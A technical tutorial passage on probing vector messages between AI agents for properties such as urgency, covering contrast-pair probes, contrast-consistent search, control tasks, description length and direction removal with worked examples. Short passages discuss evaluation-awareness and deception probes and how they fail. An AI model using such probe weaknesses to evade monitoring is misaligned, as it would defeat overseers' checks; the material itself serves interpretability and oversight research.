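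Blocking has side effects, though, because the remaining weights have to add up to 1 again. Suppose a researcher blocks position 1 in the three-position example, which had a weight of 0.6 but contributed only 0.06. The weights on the other two positions rise from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.25 and 0.75, and their contributions from 0.4 and 0.3 to 1.0 and 0.75. The head's output changes a lot, even though the blocked position contributed very little. The same happens on a larger scale with sinks. Xiao and colleagues' model broke down when it lost access to the first tokens, so the hospital's scheduler might produce nonsense if someone blocks its first position, whatever the triage message contains.

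Viveiros and colleagues' results include a likely example of such a side effect. When they made the models skip their latent vectors, which is similar to blocking every route to them, the accuracy of one model, ILVR, fell from 63% to 46% on a visual search benchmark. When they instead kept the positions and filled them with zeros, its accuracy was 65%. ILVR's accuracy seems to depend on having something in those positions, or on the extra computing steps that come with them, but not on the particular vectors it generates.

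A less disruptive alternative is to leave the attention weights unchanged and set only the value vectors at the message positions to zero, as Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) do in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. The other positions then keep their normal contributions. If blocking changes the answer but zeroing the values doesn't, the change probably comes from the attention that blocking shifts to other positions.

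Both methods remove everything in the message at once. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separate the effect of having any message from the effect of having the right one, and blocking alone can measure only the first. Suppose blocking the triage message changes 40 of 100 bookings, and the value test rules out a side effect. The scheduler then depends on something in the message, but this could be the medical department, the urgency or both.

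## Training a contrastive probe for a property such as urgency

Blocking can show that the scheduling agent depends on something in the triage agent's message, but not what. To check whether the message encodes urgency, researchers usually train a probe. They often call it a contrastive probe, which is confusing because people use "contrastive" for three different techniques.

A probe built from contrast pairs is trained on labelled examples that differ in one property, such as an urgent and a routine version of the same complaint. Contrast-consistent search uses unlabelled pairs, made by completing a question with "yes" and with "no", and searches for a direction in which the two versions get opposite scores. Contrastive learning is a way of training the model that produces the vectors, rather than a probing method. It trains the model to give similar vectors to related inputs and different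 vectors to unrelated ones.

Contrastive learning therefore changes the messages themselves, which neither kind of probe does. If developers have trained a sender to push urgent and routine messages apart, a probe will easily detect urgency in its messages, but we shouldn't expect detection to be as easy for senders without that training.

### Defining urgency and writing the pairs

A probe learns whatever distinction is in its labels, so two people labeling the same complaint should usually agree. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probing can't reveal a property that nobody thought to look for, and that it only works for concepts that researchers have defined precisely enough to produce good data. "Urgent" is not precise enough, because it could mean that the symptoms are dangerous or that the patient sounds desperate.

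*CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek et al., 2026) separates medical urgency from psychological urgency in its probes for patients' questions to a Czech cancer centre. The medical scale runs from 0 (no urgent physical problem, as in "I have a cough") through 1 (contact a doctor) to 2 (call an ambulance, as in "My face is swollen can't breathe"). The psychological scale runs from no expressed distress to suicidal intent. Labellers grade only what the text reports, so "diarrhea" on its own gets a 0 for medical urgency, even though it can be a serious side effect of immunotherapy.

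Two oncologists independently graded 200 queries. The researchers measured their agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises a difference of two grades four times as much as a difference of one. Kappa was 0.78 for medical urgency and 0.96 for psychological urgency. On a third scale, topic sensitivity, the oncologists disagreed about 101 queries, and 100 of these disagreements were about whether an acute physical emergency makes a topic highly sensitive. The researchers settled this with a rule. Looking for such disagreements before writing any pairs is worthwhile, because the pairs will otherwise contain them too.

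The two versions in a pair should differ in urgency and as little else as possible. "Chest pain that started an hour ago" and "Chest pain that has been the same for months" are a reasonable pair. "HELP, I can't breathe!!!" and "Where can I park?" are not, because they also differ in topic and punctuation. Even a good pair has some other difference, such as the words for time in the chest pain pair, so the hospital should vary how it expresses urgency across pairs. For example, some pairs could differ in the severity of the pain and others in whether the patient also feels faint.

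Real emergencies can be too rare to provide enough examples. Řeháček and colleagues had 79,658 search queries but found only 28 with the highest grade for medical urgency and 2 with the highest grade for psychological urgency, and they kept all of these for testing. For training, they had a language model rewrite harmless real queries as more urgent ones on the same topic, with similar length and tone. A second model graded each rewrite without being shown the intended grade. They kept only the rewrites whose grade it confirmed, 94% for medical urgency and 90% for psychological urgency.

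The hospital then runs the triage agent on every version and saves the vectors from the same layer and position each time. It should assign whole topics to either training or testing. If the same topics appear in both, the probe can do well on the test by learning that chest complaints are usually urgent and parking questions never are. The hospital should also hold back some senders for testing, such as triage agents with different instructions or from other hospitals. A probe can't normally carry over to a different model, because the entries in that model's vectors mean different things and the vectors may have a different length.

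### Fitting the probe

The simplest probe takes the difference between the average urgent and the average routine message. With N pairs, where uᵢ is the vector for the urgent version and rᵢ the vector for the routine one, the direction is

w = (1/N) Σ (uᵢ − rᵢ)

This is the same as subtracting the two averages, but pairing is still useful because it gives both averages the same mix of topics. A message x gets the score w·x, and the probe classifies it as urgent if the score is above a threshold, such as the score of the midpoint between the two averages.

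In a simple example, each message has only two numbers. The urgent messages are (3, 1) and (5, 1), and the routine messages are (1, 1) and (1, 3).

- The urgent average is (4, 1) and the routine average is (1, 2), so the direction is (3, −1).
- The point halfway between the averages is (2.5, 1.5), which gives a threshold of 3 × 2.5 − 1.5 = 6.
- The urgent messages score 8 and 14, and the routine ones 2 and 0, so the probe gets all four right.
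- A new message (4, 2) scores 3 × 4 − 2 = 10, so the probe classifies it as urgent.

Logistic regression is the usual alternative. It estimates the probability that a message is urgent as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

and searches for the direction w and offset b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for urgent messages and 0 for routine ones. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the probe can easily overfit. With 400 messages of 2,560 numbers each, there is almost always a direction that separates any two halves of the messages perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

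Difference of means and logistic regression can give very different results when topic and urgency overlap in the vectors. Suppose a routine message about a rash has the vector (0, 0) and an urgent one (2, 0), while a routine message about chest pain has (3, 3) and an urgent one (5, 3). The difference of means is (2, 0), and the threshold is 5. The urgent rash message scores 4 and the routine chest pain message scores 6, so the probe gets both wrong. Pairing removed the effect of topic on the estimated direction, but topic still affects each new message's score. Logistic regression would find a direction close to (1, −1), which gives both routine messages a score of 0 and both urgent ones a score of 2.

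Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, describe this as the difference between finding the direction that best separates the two classes and finding the direction in which a vector has to move for the property to change. The two directions are the same only if other features don't interfere. To read urgency from a message, the hospital wants the separating direction, which is closer to what logistic regression looks for. The difference of means suits changing the urgency better, but it is also popular for reading because it has nothing to tune and is hard to overfit with few examples.

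### CG-Probes: a test on patients' questions

Řeháček and colleagues ran the closest published test of a probe for urgency in the hospital's sense. Their vectors are text embeddings, which a separate model computes from a query, usually for search, and not messages between agents. Since there is no receiver, we can only learn from the results whether urgency is encoded.

For each scale, they computed a difference-of-means direction from the most urgent training queries (427 for medical and 395 for psychological urgency) and their harmless counterparts. Where a query had no counterpart, they subtracted the average of the harmless queries on its topic, or of all harmless queries if the topic had none. All vectors had length 1. They also compared the probes with three language models that read the query and the grade definitions. The table shows each one's agreement with the oncologists' final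 grades on about 90 real queries, again as quadratic-weighted kappa.

| Scale | Between the two oncologists | Probe (single direction) | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Psychological urgency | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0.82, after the new rule | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

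The probe's results did not differ significantly from those of the two open models on either urgency scale, though with so few queries a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. The probe needs only one pass through the embedding model and a dot product, which gave it about 30 times the throughput of the smaller open model. An operator could therefore run such a probe on every message.

The researchers also report how well the probes pick out queries with the highest grade, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.89 for medical urgency and 0.93 for psychological urgency.

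These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because Řeháček and colleagues chose the best combination of embedding model and instruction for each scale using the same real queries on which they report results. They tried four models, most with several instructions. Across the combinations, agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.65 for medical urgency and from 0.09 to 0.81 for psychological urgency. Real examples of the most serious psychological grade were so rare that about 97% of the examples of that grade in the larger evaluation pool were synthetic.

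Agreement was between 0.60 and 0.65 when the embedding model's prompt described medical urgency, and between 0.21 and 0.51 with a generic instruction or none. So whether a simple probe can find urgency in a vector depends on what the model was asked to do with the text. If a triage agent is told to sort patients by urgency, urgency may be easy to detect in its messages. It might not be if the same model were told only to name the medical department.

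The probe missed fewer emergencies than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, partly because its threshold was more cautious. Counting a grade of 0 as a miss, the probe missed none of the 28 real queries that GPT-5.4 had labelled as clear physical emergencies, and the language model missed 8. Of the 9 emergencies that the oncologists had labelled, the probe missed none and the language model missed 1. But the probe also escalated 19.5% of 133 harmless queries, while the language model escalated none. At that rate, 10,000 harmless queries would produce about 1,950 unnecessary escalations, although the rate might be lower in ordinary traffic because the researchers had selected queries that looked risky. A probe that misses none of 28 emergencies could also still have a true miss rate of around 10%.

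The probe for topic sensitivity did not separate sensitivity from topic well. The scale grades the subject itself, from administrative questions (0) through illness and treatment (1) to topics such as prognosis or fertility (2), so it is difficult to write a sensitive and a harmless query on the same topic. None of the sensitive queries had a matched counterpart, and for 82% of them the researchers subtracted the average of all grade 0 (administrative) queries. The resulting direction mostly separated clinical from administrative text and was poor at telling sensitive clinical questions from ordinary ones. Topic explained 81% of the variance in its scores, compared with 12% for medical urgency and 22% for psychological urgency.

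Řeháček and colleagues checked this by rewriting queries. Changing a query's medical urgency moved its score 3.7 times as much as paraphrasing it at the same grade. The ratio was 6.2 for psychological urgency but only 1.9 for topic sensitivity. They attribute the low ratio for sensitivity to how they built the pairs, and don't conclude that the vectors lack a direction for it. The hospital could run the same check on its triage agent, and would have reason to distrust an urgency probe if rewording a complaint moved its score nearly as much as changing the complaint's urgency.

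The two urgency directions also had a cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.60, so a probe for one will partly respond to the other. The directions may be similar because frightened patients often do have worse symptoms. A hospital that wants to book by medical need would still have to test the probe on calm descriptions of emergencies and on distressed messages about minor problems.

### Choosing the layer and the position

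The layer and position can determine whether a probe works. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes to detect whether a model is being tested or talking to an ordinary user. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in this framing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each layer, they averaged the difference in last-token hidden states across the pairs, then tested whether the resulting direction separated real conversations from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

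All six models reached an AUROC above 0.7 at their best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5. But for Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in nearly all the others. Someone who tested only a middle or late layer at the last token would have concluded that this model doesn't represent the distinction.

Averaging the probe's score over all tokens instead gave an AUROC of about 0.3 from the middle layers onwards, so the probe separated the two groups but ranked them the wrong way round. Reversing the score's sign would raise the AUROC to about 0.7, but the correct sign depended on the benchmark. When Heidari and colleagues calibrated the probe on two other benchmarks, one of maths problems and one of common misconceptions, the sign was the opposite of what MASK required. An urgency probe with this fault could work on the hospital's test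 cases and then flag routine patients as urgent at another hospital.

Researchers often try every layer and report the best one. As with attention heads, they should choose the layer using one set of examples and measure accuracy on another. Showing the results for all layers also helps, since a probe that works across a broad range of layers is less likely to be a fluke.

A probe for vector messages should also use only what the sender transmits. It can use any layer of a KV cache, but only the last layer for Interlat or the triage agent. Probes often work best on middle layers, but a successful probe on layer 15 of the triage agent would show only that the agent computed urgency at some point. The information might be lost by the last layer.

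If a message has many vectors, the hospital can train the probe on one position or on the average, as it would for a map. It can also score every vector and use the highest score, which would detect urgency even if it appears in only one vector. But using the highest score requires a stricter threshold. If each of 64 vectors independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 47% of routine messages will set off at least one.

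### Contrast-consistent search

All the probes so far need someone to label examples. People may not know the right answer or may mark a persuasive falsehood as true, so *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

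To use it for urgency, a researcher would add the question "Is this case urgent?" to each complaint and complete it once with "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions, and the researcher saves the hidden states. The most obvious difference between them is the final word, so the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

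consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, so the confidence term penalizes it. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25. The final estimated probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example.

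The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "Yes", since swapping the ends gives equally consistent answers. Burns and colleagues chose the orientation that was more accurate on the test set. This uses a little information from labels, although they also describe a way to avoid it.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Adding wrongly answered questions to one model's prompt reduced the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. This suggests that a probe might recover what a model represents as true even when its output is wrong.

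CCS is awkward to apply to messages between agents, however, because it requires a "Yes" and a "No" version of each input, and the triage agent sends only one message per patient. The hospital would have to insert the message into a model's input, add the question with each answer in turn, and read the hidden states that follow. Those states would depend on how that model processes the question as well as on the message.

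### The most prominent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth over other properties. For any yes-or-no property h of the question, equal to 1 or 0, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Both terms of the loss are then zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0. A probe for whether a complaint came from the partner hospital would therefore have zero loss, just like a probe for urgency.

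The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe can only use features that the hidden states make available, and truth could still be the easiest feature to find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. With the original prompts, unsupervised methods were good at identifying whether a review was positive. With the added words, their accuracy fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly instead.

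A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert that everyone copies. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The hospital equivalent might be a referral letter in which every case is described as urgent. A CCS probe could detect the opinion in the letter.

Schouten and Bloem help explain why CCS finds prominent features. They trained probes with only one of the two loss terms on five datasets where CCS normally works well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. The confidence term favours directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, because these make it easy to produce probabilities near 0 and 1. The logical consistency that motivated the method therefore seems to contribute less than the search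 for high variance. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that CCS makes similar predictions to PCA on the differences between "Yes" and "No" states, even though PCA doesn't use the consistency loss.

### Attempts at repair

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest that "Banana" affects CCS because models also represent combinations of features, such as "Yes" together with "Banana". The word alone should cancel out, since it appears in both versions of a pair. Suppose that in one entry, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" states averages 6 for prompts with "Banana" and 2 for prompts with "Shed", and that it is 1 higher when "Yes" is correct and 1 lower when it isn't. The four possible differences are 7, 5, 3 and 1. Subtracting the overall average of 4 leaves 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the sign indicates the word. Subtracting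 each word's own average instead leaves 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the sign indicates the correct answer.

Their method does this without knowing the words. It averages the two states in each pair, clusters the pairs by these averages, and normalises each cluster separately. In the random-word experiment with Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. The method depends on the distracting feature forming clusters, and Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish a model's representation of what is true from its representation of what a character believes.

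Schouten and Bloem address a different weakness, which is that CCS can give different probes from different random starting weights. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. They look for a direction θ in which the sum of the two states is small relative to the states themselves:

minimise ‖θ·(x⁺ + x⁻)‖ relative to ‖θ·x‖, over all pairs

This is an eigenvalue problem, so a program can solve it directly without a random start. Accuracy was similar to that of CCS. Researchers can also use the eigenvalues to check whether a dataset isolates a single contrasting feature, but not to identify that feature.

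Their results also show how much the reading position matters. For true and false statements about cities, the PCA version of the method was 99% accurate at the token containing the answer and 51% accurate at the full stop right after it. CCS and the new methods worked at both positions.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) proposes a way to check a probe rather than repair it. The researchers trained CCS probes on pairs of harmful and safe statements, many of which differed only by the word "not". They then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" and measured how consistently the probes treated the statements as opposites. In the larger models, this replacement changed the consistency measures far more than mixing in pairs with different wording did. This suggests that the probes responded to the negation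 and not just to an extra word. The hospital could similarly replace "suddenly" or "severe" with a nonsense word and check that the urgency score drops.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent tests, and the results are not encouraging. The tests covered CCS, PCA, prompting methods and probes trained with labels on a much easier task. Adding a character's agreement to one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution lowered it by less than 2 points for most methods, presumably because tense is less prominent. On political statements, nearly all methods predicted the speaker's political leaning better than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness. Combining many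 probes helped in some cases but not reliably.

Canavan and colleagues also tested unbalanced data, which matters for urgency because most patients are routine. They trained probes to distinguish malicious from safe computer commands when 99% or all of the training examples were safe. None of the unsupervised methods had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on simple, labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with a large model, but only 0.67 with a smaller one. People who write their own labelled pairs can avoid the imbalance by including as many urgent examples as routine ones.

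Unsupervised methods also can't find a definition that is specific to one hospital. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a related method that gives examples labels that are consistent with each other. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but didn't tell the model, the method did no better than guessing. If the hospital defines "urgent" as "needs an appointment within four hours", nothing in the unlabelled messages would reveal that definition.

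Labelled contrast pairs are therefore the better choice for urgency, since clinicians can tell which complaints are urgent and mostly agree. CCS is more attractive for a property such as the truth of a sender's claim when nobody can check it. But then there are also no labels for checking whether the probe has found the wrong feature, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

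## What a probe's accuracy does and does not establish

Suppose the hospital trains a probe on labelled pairs, and it classifies 95 of 100 new messages correctly. This does not establish that the triage agent's message conveys urgency to the scheduler. The probe could be just as accurate if it had learned the labels by itself instead of finding urgency in the vectors, if it had found something that usually accompanies urgency, or if the scheduler did not use what the probe found.

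### Control tasks

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any labelling of its inputs, so high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training the same probes on random labels. They used vectors from ELMo, an older language model, because earlier probes had predicted each word's part of speech from them. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

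They call the difference between accuracy on the real and the random tags selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags, but it learned the meaningless tags almost as well. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe, didn't reliably help. Small hidden layers did, and in some cases so did weight decay and fewer training examples.

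Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself, which helps a probe guess the tag.

The hospital needs random labels that carry over to the test set, so it could give each complaint topic a random label and test the probe on new messages about the same topics. If it tossed a coin for every message, any probe would score about 50% on new messages, however flexible it was. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to hidden states from a chain of reasoning, where a probe could exploit a state's position in the chain. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another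 shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. The hospital could likewise shuffle the urgency labels within each topic. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels does as well as the original probe, the original has probably learned only the topics.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a probe's accuracy on random labels doesn't come from the probe alone. The objection seems right, since the probe needs information from a word's vector to recognise the word. The paper's prompting-based method scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore more useful for choosing between probes on the same vectors than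 for measuring in absolute terms what the vectors contain.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard the labels are to learn. In its setup, two people have the vectors, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9.

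In one version, the online code, the first block of labels is sent without a probe. Both people then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain it on everything so far, and continue. With K classes and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed over the later labels

where each p comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

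Suppose the hospital has 800 messages, half of them urgent, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. Without a probe, encoding the labels takes 800 bits. If a probe gives the correct labels in the last three blocks probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the total is about 192 bits. If a second probe learns more slowly and gives them probabilities of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.95, the total is about 340 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the second needs many more examples to get there.

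Description length can distinguish real tags from random ones when accuracy does not. On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov found that a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to encode and the real ones 173,000. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten versions of the probe, while description length was never shorter for them. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. For part of speech, on the first layer above the embeddings, accuracy was 97.8% for a trained network and 95.7% for one whose weights above the embeddings were random, while the description lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

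A short code means that the vectors contain an easily learned regularity that matches the labels, but it doesn't identify that regularity. If nearly all urgent complaints arrive on one form, the form's headings would also give a very short code.

### What the text already predicts

Urgency may be obvious from the words of a complaint, in which case a probe can succeed even if the triage agent did little more than copy them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing each probe score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The share of the available range that the probe recovers is

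(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. On new data that contained less information, a probe's score for one intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the share of that range the probe recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82. The lower score was therefore not evidence that the model's vectors had got worse. The hospital might see the same drop at a clinic where patients write only a few words.

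Garg also revisited four influential studies that claim language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth and their users' demographics. Some of these claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

If a classifier that counts words in the complaints is right 93% of the time, the probe's 95% accuracy is poor evidence that the triage agent worked out the urgency. But the message can still encode the urgency. The scheduler never sees the complaint, so even a copied word could be useful to it.

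### Companions of urgency

A probe can also detect a property that tends to occur with urgency. In the earlier example with two numbers per message, the probe had the direction (3, −1) and a threshold of 6, and it classified a new message (4, 2) as urgent. Suppose the first number increases with the length of the complaint, and the patients in the training set happened to write more about urgent problems. If (4, 2) comes from someone who wrote at length about a repeat prescription, the probe is wrong. It would also miss a short urgent complaint at (2, 1), which scores 5. It still classified all four training messages correctly, and it would do well on any test set where urgent complaints are long.

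Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for a property such as urgency can use a feature that only correlates with it, even when the property's own features would give 100% accuracy. The proof covers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the dividing line and the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights tends towards the same solution on separable data.

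For example, suppose one number in each message is 1 for urgent complaints and −1 for routine ones, and another is 1 for long complaints and −1 for short ones. If all urgent training complaints are long and all routine ones are short, the urgent messages are (1, 1) and the routine ones are (−1, −1). Urgency alone separates them with a margin of 1, but the sum of both numbers gives a margin of √2 ≈ 1.41, so the probe weights them equally. Adding extreme exceptions, such as a very urgent short complaint at (3, −1) and a very routine long one at (−3, 1), doesn't change the probe. It would classify an ordinary routine complaint that is extremely long, at (−1, 3), as urgent.

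Matched pairs help if their writers controlled for features that accompany urgency, for example by making the urgent and routine versions equally long. Testing on held-out topics and senders reveals such a feature if it varies between topics or senders, but not if it is present everywhere. If a language model wrote all the urgent versions, phrases it uses often might appear across every topic and sender, so the hospital also needs complaints from real patients.

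For companions it can name, the hospital should report accuracy on the exceptions, such as short urgent and long routine complaints. If 90% of test complaints follow the usual pattern, a probe that only detects length is right 90% of the time overall and never on the exceptions. Kumar and colleagues turn this into a score:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy on exceptions) / (accuracy of a clean probe on exceptions)|

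They estimate the clean probe's accuracy by training on data where the companion doesn't vary, such as only long complaints. If the hospital's probe gets 60% of the exceptions right and the clean probe 90%, the score is 0.33.

*Position* (2026) tested published deception probes on honest prompts that resemble deception, such as requests to play a medieval peasant with false beliefs or translate someone else's deceptive line, and the probes often had high false-positive rates. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception and finds that they differ most in their training data, which determines how well they separate the intended concept from others. A comparable test for an urgency probe would use a non-urgent patient message that mentions an emergency, such as "An ambulance brought me in with a stroke last year, and I need a copy of the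 letter."

### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weak evidence that the property is absent. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) write in *Amnesic Probing* that a model cannot use information if a probe for it performs at chance, but this is too strong for linear probes. Suppose urgent messages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and routine ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but the product of the two numbers is 1 for urgent messages and −1 for routine ones. A scheduler with many nonlinear layers could compute something close to that product.

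A linear probe may also be too restricted. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes that used a single direction had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used at least five directions exceeded 0.90. The signal was spread over many weak features. Reading the wrong layer can hide a property completely, as Heidari and colleagues found for evaluation awareness in Nemotron3-49B.

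A probe can fail in a new setting because the vectors represent the property differently there. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes did worse on new types of data, particularly with long answers, but probes trained and tested on each type separately still worked well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends testing one fixed direction in every condition and reporting its scores next to those of newly trained probes. If the fixed direction fails but the new probes succeed, the vectors still contain the information.

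Small test sets add uncertainty. An approximate 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p measured on n messages is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a probe classifies 28 of 50 messages correctly, its accuracy is 56%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 70%. That result is consistent with either a useless probe or a moderately good one. With 280 of 500 correct, the interval is 52% to 60%, so the probe is weak but probably better than chance. These intervals assume that the messages are independent. Fifty messages from five topics provide less evidence than fifty from fifty different topics, so their interval should be wider.

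### Rare properties

Accuracy on balanced pairs can be very misleading when the property is rare. Suppose a probe detects 90% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 5% of routine ones. On a test set that is half urgent, its accuracy is 92.5% and about 95% of its alarms are correct. But if only 1% of 10,000 real messages are urgent, it flags 90 of the 100 urgent ones and 495 of the 9,900 routine ones, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. In general, if r is the share of urgent messages, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

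rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

Neither overall accuracy nor AUROC shows this. Accuracy is about 95% here, but a program that called every message routine would reach 99%. AUROC doesn't depend on how common urgent messages are.

Half the alarms would be correct if the false-alarm rate were about 0.9%, but a typical set of contrast pairs is too small to confirm a rate that low. If a probe flags none of 100 routine test messages, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%, in which case only 23% of its alarms would be correct. The hospital therefore needs many more routine test messages than urgent ones.

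### Removing the direction

To test whether the scheduler uses what the probe found, the hospital can remove it from the message and see whether the bookings change. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the program replaces each message x with

x′ = x − (w·x)w

All messages then have the same score on that probe. Other directions may still reveal urgency, so amnesic probing trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe does much better than guessing the most common label.

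Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose vectors have 768 numbers, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Without any removal, it was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
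|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions, which suggests that the model uses it. A probe could predict the start of a phrase well (always guessing the most common answer gives 59%), but removing that information didn't hurt word prediction, so it seems to be encoded at that layer without being used there. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys almost all the information. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with importance to word prediction, though with so few properties the test could have detected only a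 very strong one.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why removing only one direction, as many researchers do, is inadequate. If a message contains urgency twice, as (y, y), a probe might use only the first number. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read urgency from the second number. The bookings will change if the scheduler uses the first number and stay the same if it uses the second, but the message still contains urgency in both cases.

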